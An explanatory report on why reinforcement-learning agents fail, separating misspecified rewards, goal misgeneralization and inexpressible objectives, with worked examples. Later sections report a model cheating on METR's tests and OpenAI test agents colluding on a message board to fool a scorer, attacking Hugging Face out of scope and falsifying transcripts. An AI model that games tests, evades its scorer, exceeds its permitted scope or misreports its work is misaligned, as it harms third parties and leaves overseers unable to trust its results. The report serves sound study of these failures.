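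A success rate can hide this failure, because an agent on its way to the end of the level often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication with 100,000 training levels, the trained agent picked up the coin in 59.1% of test levels, while a baseline agent picked it up in 55.5%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. A tester needs to know how often an agent picks up the coin by accident before concluding that it learned to pursue the coin.

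More varied training helped a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often. Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level, and their agent then found coins anywhere. But a little variety isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

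The researchers expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is easier to learn than the intended one, because it involves simpler features or provides more frequent feedback. In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

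The coin and chest rewards specified the goal clearly, so those failures lie in what the agent learned. A second maze is a less clear case. The agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, but the designers had never specified whether colour or shape mattered, so this is better described as a gap in the specification.

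Those rewards are also Markov rewards that express their tasks exactly, so a more expressive kind of reward would not have prevented the failure. According to *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), what a system learns beyond its training data depends on its *inductive biases*, the preferences that come from its architecture, training method and similar choices. AISI says that most current explanations of why large language models fail in unfamiliar situations are stories told after the fact rather than quantitative theories that could have predicted the failures.

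### Searching for situations that expose the wrong goal

Random variation may produce too few levels where the intended goal and the substitute lead to different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes searching for those levels deliberately.

Suppose the parcel robot earns 1 for a delivery and 0 otherwise, without discounting. In 99% of its training buildings, the customer's office is at the end of the corridor, so a robot that always goes there delivers in 99% of them. If training can stop anywhere within 0.02 of the best average return, it may produce this robot. If the office is elsewhere in 90% of the buildings where the robot later works, it will deliver in 10% of them.

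Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their alternative, an adversary chooses the training levels where the agent has the most regret, meaning its return falls furthest short of the best possible. In the example, the adversary picks buildings where the office isn't at the end of the corridor, and the robot's regret there is 1. To bring its worst-case regret down to 0.02, the robot has to deliver almost everywhere.

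The proof of this guarantee assumes that the agent can see which level it is in. Some policy is then optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.02 of that minimum loses at most 0.02 in each level, and therefore at most 0.02 on average over any mixture of levels.

An adversary that only tried to minimise the agent's return would be less useful, because it could choose levels where no policy does well. The agent would learn little about the intended goal from those levels.

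Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents in grid worlds. Agents trained on a fixed random mixture of levels learned the wrong goal. Regret-based methods were more robust, but they sometimes failed too, because they don't always find a policy with the lowest worst-case regret. More advanced versions failed less often.

This is promising, but the guarantee depends on the strong assumptions that the adversary has access to levels that expose the wrong goal and that the reward is correct in those levels. Rare levels are where a designer is most likely to have overlooked something, so the search could lead the agent to errors in the reward. The result about ordinary training shows only that a policy with the wrong goal can be close enough to optimal, not that training will find that policy. The 2% result in CoinRun suggests that it often won't.

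### A task that no fixed amount of practice guarantees

More expressive objectives can make learning harder. Linear temporal logic lets a designer require that something happens eventually or holds forever, which discounted rewards cannot fully reproduce. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that a standard guarantee about learning is impossible for most such requirements.

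The guarantee is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. The designer chooses an error $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, and the algorithm must find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards. For temporal logic, Yang and colleagues prove that such an algorithm exists for a formula if and only if a fixed number of steps always settles whether a run satisfies it. "Leave the room within 100 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually leave the room" and "never enter the server room" do not.

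Their small example works like a room with two buttons, which a robot should eventually leave. In one building, each press of button A opens the door with probability $p$, each press of button B jams it permanently with probability $p$, and otherwise nothing happens. In another building, the buttons are swapped. In either building, the robot is certain to leave eventually if it keeps pressing the right button. But for any policy, the chances of leaving in the two buildings add up to 1, so no policy is close to optimal in both.

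Suppose the robot practises with $N$ presses. With probability $(1-p)^N$, none of them has any effect, and the robot has learned nothing about which building it is in. It can then do no better than guess, so in at least one of the buildings its overall chance of failure is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^N$. Keeping this below $\delta$ requires

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

To keep its failure probability to 5%, the robot needs 22 presses if $p = 0.1$, 2,302 if $p = 0.001$, and about 2.3 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since it doesn't know $p$, no fixed number of presses is enough. Yang and colleagues tested existing algorithms on this example and found that the number of samples the algorithms needed rose steeply as $p$ fell.

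Better exploration doesn't remove the problem, because the proof already lets the learner try any action in any state. The problem also arises when the objective is a Markov reward rather than a logical formula. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses the example of an agent that should stay in one state forever. A designer can express this goal with a Markov reward of 1 for each step in that state, if the agent maximises its average reward over an endless run. The agent still has to find out which action carries a tiny risk of leaving.

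A robot that presses a button forever is certain to leave eventually if each press has a one-in-a-million chance of opening the door, but it never leaves if the chance is zero. Discounted rewards cannot reproduce this jump in the probability of leaving. The jump also makes it hard to check what the agent learned, because no fixed amount of practice reliably distinguishes the two cases.

### How to get a guarantee back

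Discounting removes the jump. Suppose the robot earns 1 for leaving, with $\gamma = 0.99$. Pressing the right button has an expected return of $p/(1-\gamma(1-p))$, which is 0.92 for $p = 0.1$ but 0.0001 for $p$ of one in a million. When the effect is too rare to notice, a wrong guess barely lowers the expected return.

But discounting also changes the task. Suppose one exit opens immediately with probability 0.6 and otherwise locks forever, while a second is certain to open after 100 steps. A robot whose goal is to leave eventually should wait for the second. With $\gamma = 0.99$, waiting is worth only $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so the robot chooses the first exit. With $\gamma = 0.999$ it would wait, but the discount it needs depends on the environment. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 proof by Alur and co-authors that no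 translation of such goals into discounted rewards preserves even near-optimality when the environment is unknown.

A deadline has similar effects. The goal "leave within 100 steps" is learnable, but it gives no credit for leaving at step 101 and would make the robot gamble if waiting took slightly longer. A deadline is a good solution if the operator really has one, but an arbitrary deadline distorts the goal.

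The designer can instead keep the original task and supply information about the environment. If the designer knows that each button works at least once in 1,000 presses on average, 2,302 practice presses are enough to reduce the probability of failure to 5%. Perez and colleagues use the *recurrence time*, which measures how long a run usually takes to reveal its long-term behaviour. Their algorithm needs only a polynomial number of samples if it is given the recurrence time.

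The required knowledge may be hard to get, though. Perez and colleagues give an upper bound on the recurrence time for designers who know only the smallest transition probability. For 10 states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and an error of 0.1, the bound is about 600 billion steps. The real time may be far shorter, but a guarantee based on this bound would have no practical use.

Palasamudram and colleagues remove the need for this knowledge by guessing a lower bound on the transition probabilities in stages. At stage $k$, their algorithm assumes that no possible transition has a probability below $1/2^k$, and it aims for an error and a failure probability of $1/2^k$. If the smallest probability is 0.001, the assumption becomes true at stage 10. In the button example, the chance of choosing the wrong policy at that stage or any later one is then at most $1/2^{10} + 1/2^{11} + \cdots = 1/2^9$,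 or about 0.2%. They prove that, for any task of reaching a target state, with probability 1 the algorithm eventually produces only optimal policies, and they report that it found such policies quickly on standard benchmarks.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the smallest transition probability is unknown to the robot, so it can't determine when the assumption becomes true. The policy at stage 5 may be wrong with no sign that it is. That may be acceptable for a system that can keep practising safely, but an operator who must decide today whether to deploy the robot needs a different kind of assurance.

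### When a richer objective is worth it

Rewards that use memory can express more than Markov rewards without losing the guarantee of learnability. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) proves that an objective is learnable from a finite number of samples if it is *uniformly continuous*. Roughly, this means that any two runs that agree for long enough at the start must have nearly the same score. A discounted reward with bounded values meets this condition even if it depends on the whole history, because events far in the future can change the return only slightly.

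Learning may still take a very long time. With $\gamma = 0.99$, all the rewards after about step 460 can together contribute less than 1% of the maximum return, and a history-based reward may treat every sequence of that length differently. If the reward depends only on a small memory, such as which side of the corridor the robot chose, the agent doesn't need to distinguish all those sequences. A formal task description can even make learning easier. Yang and colleagues note that researchers have used temporal logic to generate shaping rewards automatically.

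Constraints on discounted costs should not cause the same difficulty as "always" and "eventually". The expected number of breakages changes smoothly with the transition probabilities, so an agent whose estimates of those probabilities are slightly wrong exceeds its limit only slightly.

A richer objective therefore helps most when the Markov reward leaves out something the agent can observe and remember, or when the designer wants to limit a discounted average. When success depends on events that may be arbitrarily rare or late, a richer objective moves the difficulty into learning, and the designer usually has to accept a weaker requirement that finite experience can test.

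For example, test runs can't prove that the parcel robot will never fall down the stairs, but its operator can require that it falls in fewer than one run in 1,000. If it fell in one run in 1,000 on average, it would complete 3,000 independent runs without a fall only about 5% of the time, so 3,000 clean runs are good evidence that it meets the requirement. That evidence applies only to buildings like the ones in the test. If the stairs were always at the left-hand end of the corridor, the robot may have learned to avoid the left-hand end instead of the stairs.

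## Finding the cause of documented failures

Suppose the parcel robot passes its 3,000 test runs and then falls down the stairs in a new building. The operator could raise the penalty for falling, train the robot in more buildings, add a sensor, or replace part of the reward with a constraint. Each of these addresses a different cause and may do nothing about the others. Three questions, asked in order, help to narrow the cause down:

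1. Did the reward used in training score the bad behaviour above the wanted behaviour? If not, suspect a learning failure.
2. If it did, could another Markov reward on the same state rank the two correctly? If so, the reward was misspecified.
3. If no such reward exists, would more memory or better observations make one possible? If so, the state description was too thin.

If even adding information to the state wouldn't help, no reward can express the requirement, and the designer needs a constraint or another kind of objective. A limit on average breakages is an example of such a requirement.

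### Choosing what to compare

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* gives a practical test for loopholes in a reward. The operator takes the run that contains the bad behaviour, changes it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and compares the two returns. If the bad version has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. A single run's return may be due to luck, so comparing expected returns is better where the operator can estimate them. If a multiplier or a learned reward model changed during training, the operator also needs the version that was in use when the agent learned the behaviour.

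Whether a failure looks like a learning failure or misspecification can depend on which alternative it is compared with. Under the reward that the operator drafted earlier, an intact delivery earned 4, a fall −6 and a whole run on the charger −20. Falling scores worse than delivering, which suggests a learning failure, but better than staying on the charger, which suggests misspecification. Both diagnoses are right if the robot had not yet learned to deliver, because the reward then favoured going to the stairs over staying on the charger. Either better training or a larger penalty for falls might have prevented the accident, so it has no single cause.

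The second question has the opposite problem, because for a single pair of behaviours the answer is almost always yes. Let $\eta^{g}$ and $\eta^{b}$ be the occupancy measures of the good and the bad policy, and use their difference as the reward, $R = \eta^{g} - \eta^{b}$. Then

$$J(g) - J(b) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,\bigl(\eta^{g}(s,a) - \eta^{b}(s,a)\bigr) = \sum_{s,a} \bigl(\eta^{g}(s,a) - \eta^{b}(s,a)\bigr)^2.$$

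This is positive unless the two policies spend the same discounted time on every state-action pair. The reward is positive for what the good policy does more often than the bad one, and negative for what it does less often.

Even in the XOR task, for any one good policy and any one bad policy, there is a Markov reward that ranks the good one higher. The conflict appears only when a single reward must satisfy all of these rankings. An investigator therefore has to list the other behaviours that a repaired reward must still rank correctly, and test whether one Markov reward can satisfy the whole list, for example with the linear program of Abel and colleagues. A report of one failure rarely includes such a list, so it can almost never show that a task was inexpressible.

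### A boat that circled instead of racing

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of a faulty reward, which comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and trained an agent to maximise it.

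The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored higher than a boat can by completing the course normally. On average, it scored 20% higher than human players.

The reward in use ranked circling above racing. The cause was misspecification rather than a limit of Markov rewards, because another Markov reward would have ranked them correctly. For example, if the reward is 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor below 1, the fastest finish is optimal and endless circling earns nothing. The state has to record how far round the course the boat has travelled, or the agent could turn round at the start and cross the line from the wrong side, but this is easy to track in a racing game.

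Google DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it wasn't potential-based. This simplifies slightly, since the score was the agent's only reward and there was no separate reward for finishing. The description still suggests a repair that keeps the targets as a guide. The designer would reward finishing and add a shaping reward based on a potential $\Phi$, the number of targets currently knocked over. Ignoring discounting, the agent would gain 1 when it hits a target and lose 1 when the target reappears, so a full circle would earn nothing.

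OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, adding human feedback, or inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games. None of these needs a more expressive kind of reward, which fits the diagnosis. The last could bring back the same fault, though, because an agent trained on games where driving off the road is penalized only lightly might conclude that it matters little where the stakes are higher.

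### Driving rewards that favour a crash

Researchers can also find a faulty reward before any agent exploits it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* surveyed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely. For nine of the ten, it could estimate the return of a car that crashes halfway to its destination and of a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crashing car the higher return.

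Such a reward is easy to write by accident. Suppose a car earns 1 for each kilometre of progress and loses 2 for a crash. On a ten-kilometre trip, crashing halfway earns $5 - 2 = 3$, while staying parked earns 0.

A penalty large enough to reverse that preference may still be far too small. With a reward of 1 per kilometre and a penalty of $P$ per crash, driving scores higher than staying parked whenever the car averages more than $P$ kilometres between crashes. A penalty of 25 reverses the preference, since crashing halfway now earns −20, but driving still scores higher than staying parked for a car that crashes every 30 kilometres. If the designer will accept no less than a million kilometres between crashes, the penalty has to be a million.

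The survey made the same kind of calculation for the nine published rewards. None of them demanded safer driving than its rough estimate for a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

A larger penalty would fix this fault, so it is misspecification. But a designer might choose a small penalty because a large one can keep an agent from ever learning its task, as it did with Achiam and colleagues' four-legged robot. The survey suggests starting from a better policy or gradually raising the penalty to its true value. A designer who does neither may avoid a learning failure by accepting a misspecified reward.

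These results concern the rewards as written. The survey found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in how the trained agents drove, perhaps because designers who worked by trial and error would have noticed them and adjusted the reward. It also calculated returns without discounting, although nearly all the papers used discounting in training. Discounting shrinks the penalty for a distant crash, so an agent in training may have faced a different ranking. The survey gives one milder example from observed behaviour, in which the cars in the racing game missed the best path because they kept trying to stay in the centre of the track, as their reward encouraged.

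*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating rewards apart from this survey's manual checks, and described those checks as hard to carry out. In a domain as complex as driving, nobody can verify by hand that a reward never encourages bad behaviour. This is a serious objection to relying on the checks before training, but it matters less after a failure, when the investigator already knows which behaviour to score.

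### When the reward can't see what matters

The driving survey warns that a reward for progress alone may produce harsh acceleration, because it leaves out the passengers' comfort. Failing to penalise acceleration is misspecification, since acceleration can be calculated from the current and next speed and a Markov reward can penalise it. But comfort also depends on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Calculating jerk takes three successive speeds, so a reward based only on the current and next speed cannot penalise it.

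Suppose a car can travel at speed 1 or 2, and compare these two drives:

- Smooth: 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1
- Jerky: 1, 2, 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1

In the smooth drive, the car holds its speed for at least a step between speeding up and slowing down. In the jerky one, it speeds up, brakes and speeds up again in consecutive steps. Both drives contain the same eight steps in a different order: two from speed 1 to 2, two from 2 to 1, two at a constant 1 and two at a constant 2. Without discounting, every reward that depends only on the current and next speed therefore gives both drives the same total.

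Adding the previous speed to the state solves the problem, which a better reward on the same state would not do. The survey raises a similar issue about regions, where people may want different things from a driver. If the car's observations include the region, one reward can serve every region.

### A language model that cheated in testing

With recent AI systems, investigators usually don't know what reward the developer used. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts a model as cheating if the model tries to exploit bugs in the test environment or to use a strategy that the task forbids.

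GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model that METR had tested with the same standard software for running agents. Its estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored the attempts in which cheating was detected.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
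| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measure of the model's ability, but they show how strongly a score can favour undetected cheating.

A simple model shows what a grader has to do to discourage cheating. Suppose it gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and catches a fraction $q$ of cheats, which then also get 0. The rest pass. Cheating earns $1-q$ on average, while an honest attempt earns its chance of success, $p$. A grader that catches 90% of cheats therefore still favours cheating on any task that the model would honestly solve less than 10% of the time. If the grader also subtracts a penalty $c$ for each cheat that it catches, honesty pays when

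$$c > \frac{1-q-p}{q}.$$

For a task that the model has no honest way to solve, a penalty of just over 0.11 is enough if $q = 0.9$, but it has to exceed 99 if $q = 0.01$. If the grader catches nothing, no penalty works. So an ordinary reward can rank honest work above cheating if the grader has some way to tell them apart.

This doesn't tell us why GPT-5.6 Sol cheats, because METR tested the finished model and not the rewards that trained it. If OpenAI's training graders gave full marks to similar cheats, the cause is misspecification. If they rewarded only honest solutions and the model still learned to pass tests by any means, it is a learning failure. METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can influence the rate, so part of the difference between models may come from the test itself. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that OpenAI acknowledges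 instances of cheating in its own documentation, so the developer and the tester agree that it happens. OpenAI could get much closer to the cause by running its training graders on recorded cheats to see how they score them.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave outside investigators access to the agents' records, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

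In each task, an agent had to exploit a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to fool the automated scorer, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked.

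The test's scorer ranked cheating above honesty because it checked only whether the flag was correct. Within hours, the agents had found a forbidden way to work out their flags, and they could have received full marks for submitting them. An agent that honestly reported that its task was impossible would presumably have received nothing.

But the scorer alone doesn't explain the attack, which gained the agents nothing under the scoring rule. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, and they spent days trying to get round that check. These runs were an evaluation rather than training, so the agents' readiness to cheat, and to break into another company's systems to do so, must have come from somewhere else.

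The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, but Wijk and colleagues mention two clues. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. One researcher also noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. If training rewarded results that agents achieved through unsanctioned channels, the reward was misspecified. If it rewarded only permitted collaboration and the agents extended the habit to other settings, the reward was correct but the agents generalised badly from it.

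Some agents gave up the chance to complete their own task to run experiments for the group. If each agent was rewarded only for its own result, giving up could never score higher than carrying on, so this looks like evidence of a learning failure. But it would also make sense if the training reward depended on the whole team's results. Many of these agents also already believed their own task was hopeless, so they had little to lose. The behaviour fits too many explanations for us to identify its cause.

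The case does contain a small example of inexpressibility. A flag is the same whether the agent obtained it by a permitted or a forbidden route, so a reward that depends only on the submitted flag cannot rank one route above the other. The remedy is to record how the agent got the flag and make the reward depend on that too. The record also has to be accurate. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined, although all the cases they found were small tests.

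Impossible tasks need a different change. The scorer could give an agent a fraction $b$ of full credit for reporting that a task is impossible, without checking whether that is true. If the agent can't cheat, it does best to report whenever its chance of success, $p$, is below $b$. With $b = 0.1$, it would give up only on tasks it would solve less than 10% of the time. Combined with a penalty for detectable cheating, this credit would rank honest behaviour above the alternatives without a new kind of objective. Training might still fail to produce honest agents.

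The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which sometimes made mistakes. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators say no redactions were important to their conclusions except where noted. Their account is probably reliable in outline, and they are open about what they could not check.

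### Side effects and irreversible harm

Requirements about side effects are a likely place to find a real limit of rewards, because these requirements often concern what remains possible. The Hugging Face incident includes two examples.

On 4 July, before the attack, heavy use by agents caused an outage of an internal software repository at OpenAI. Probably no single agent was responsible. Suppose such a repository fails when it receives more than 10,000 requests an hour. If 100 agents make 50 requests each, the total is 5,000 and nothing happens. If 1,000 agents do the same, the total is 50,000 and the repository goes down. An agent that sees only its own requests is in the same state in both cases, so no Markov reward on that state can allow 50 requests in one and forbid them in the other. If the agent can also see the repository's load, a penalty for adding requests when the load is high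 does the job. (An engineer could also limit the traffic directly and leave the reward alone.)

During the attack, one agent realised it could delete or restart machines Hugging Face was using. It held back because of the ethical risk, but kept using the company's systems. A designer who wanted to guarantee such restraint might require that an agent never make a change it can't undo. This is a modal task, and an ordinary reward can express it only if the designer knows which actions are irreversible in that environment. Nobody had planned for these agents to be inside Hugging Face, so nobody could have listed the irreversible actions there in advance.

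Of these cases, this one comes closest to a limit of reward itself. Even here, a much simpler requirement that agents act only on their assigned targets would have prevented the harm. In a test environment, that requirement amounts to a list of permitted actions, which a Markov reward can express. The agents also understood it. Wijk and colleagues found that they often acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but rarely stopped because of it. A modal requirement would have been a second safeguard.

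That argument wouldn't work for an agent whose permitted area contains things it can ruin. A robot that tidies a workshop has to move the objects in it, so telling it to stay in the workshop doesn't protect a half-finished model on the bench. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* discusses a proposal by Amodei and co-authors to penalise an agent's impact on its environment when the designer can't list everything that matters, and warns that this penalty may have the same problems as reward shaping, since it also affects behaviour without measuring what the designer wants.

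### What collections of failures leave out

In the boat race, the driving rewards and the security test, a better Markov reward or a fuller state would have ranked the behaviours correctly. These cases are well known because something visible went wrong, and larger collections have the same bias, so neither shows that inexpressibility hardly ever matters.

Victoria Krakovna's *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018) collected unintended behaviours from several earlier lists and invited readers to submit more. Krakovna looked for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". This is sensible for a list meant to show that a danger is real, but it also makes misspecification look more common, compared with other causes, than it is.

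A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that, of 1,000 failures, 300 come from misspecification, 600 from poor learning and 100 from requirements that no Markov reward expresses. If a list includes 10% of the first group, 1% of the second and none of the third, it contains 30 cases of misspecification and 6 learning failures. Misspecification then makes up 83% of the list but only 30% of all failures.

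Failures caused by requirements that a reward cannot express are especially likely to be missing from the list, because they often take the form of suboptimal solutions, which the list leaves out. Suppose the available software accepts only a reward, so the parcel robot's operator replaces the breakage limit with a penalty of 25 per breakage. The robot then always takes the slow route. It breaks nothing and exploits no loophole, but it earns less than the limit would have allowed. Nobody would submit this to a list of strange AI behaviour, and the operator may eventually forget that the original requirement was different.

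Records of documented failures also omit misspecification that nobody has detected. METR found it reassuring that the bad behaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol was fairly overt and that OpenAI detected and reported it. If future models showed much less of it, METR could become more concerned, because the models might have learned to evade detection.

General incident records don't classify failures by whether a different reward would have helped. The AI Incident Database, for example, labels the boat race by area of risk, main cause (AI or person), when the risk arose, and whether the outcome was intended. Its entry gives the timing as "post-deployment", although the boat was part of a research experiment.

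A better estimate would start with a sample that was not selected for failures. The driving survey is a step towards this, because its 19 papers include every one it found on the subject at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, whether or not anything had gone wrong. Its seven out of nine is therefore better evidence of how often published driving rewards are misspecified than any number of anecdotes. However, the survey covers only one field up to 2021 and did not test whether any requirement was inexpressible. Booth and colleagues also avoided selecting for failures, by recruiting people to study, but gave them a task that a Markov reward was known to express.

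*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that aviation and healthcare have formal systems for reporting accidents and near-misses, which support both reviews of single cases and searches for patterns. For AI systems, METR has called for independent investigations that include root causes. The Decoder reports that these would examine whether a behaviour can be traced to particular training runs that reinforced it. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

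Such investigations could separate misspecification from learning failure, because they would show how the training reward scored the behaviour. To find inexpressible requirements, a reviewer also needs to know what the designers wanted before they chose a reward. It would be enough for the designers to write a short list of requirements at the start of a project and leave any they later drop on the list. If the parcel robot's operator had written down "at most 0.1 breakages per run on average", a reviewer could see at once that the penalty of 25 specifies something different.
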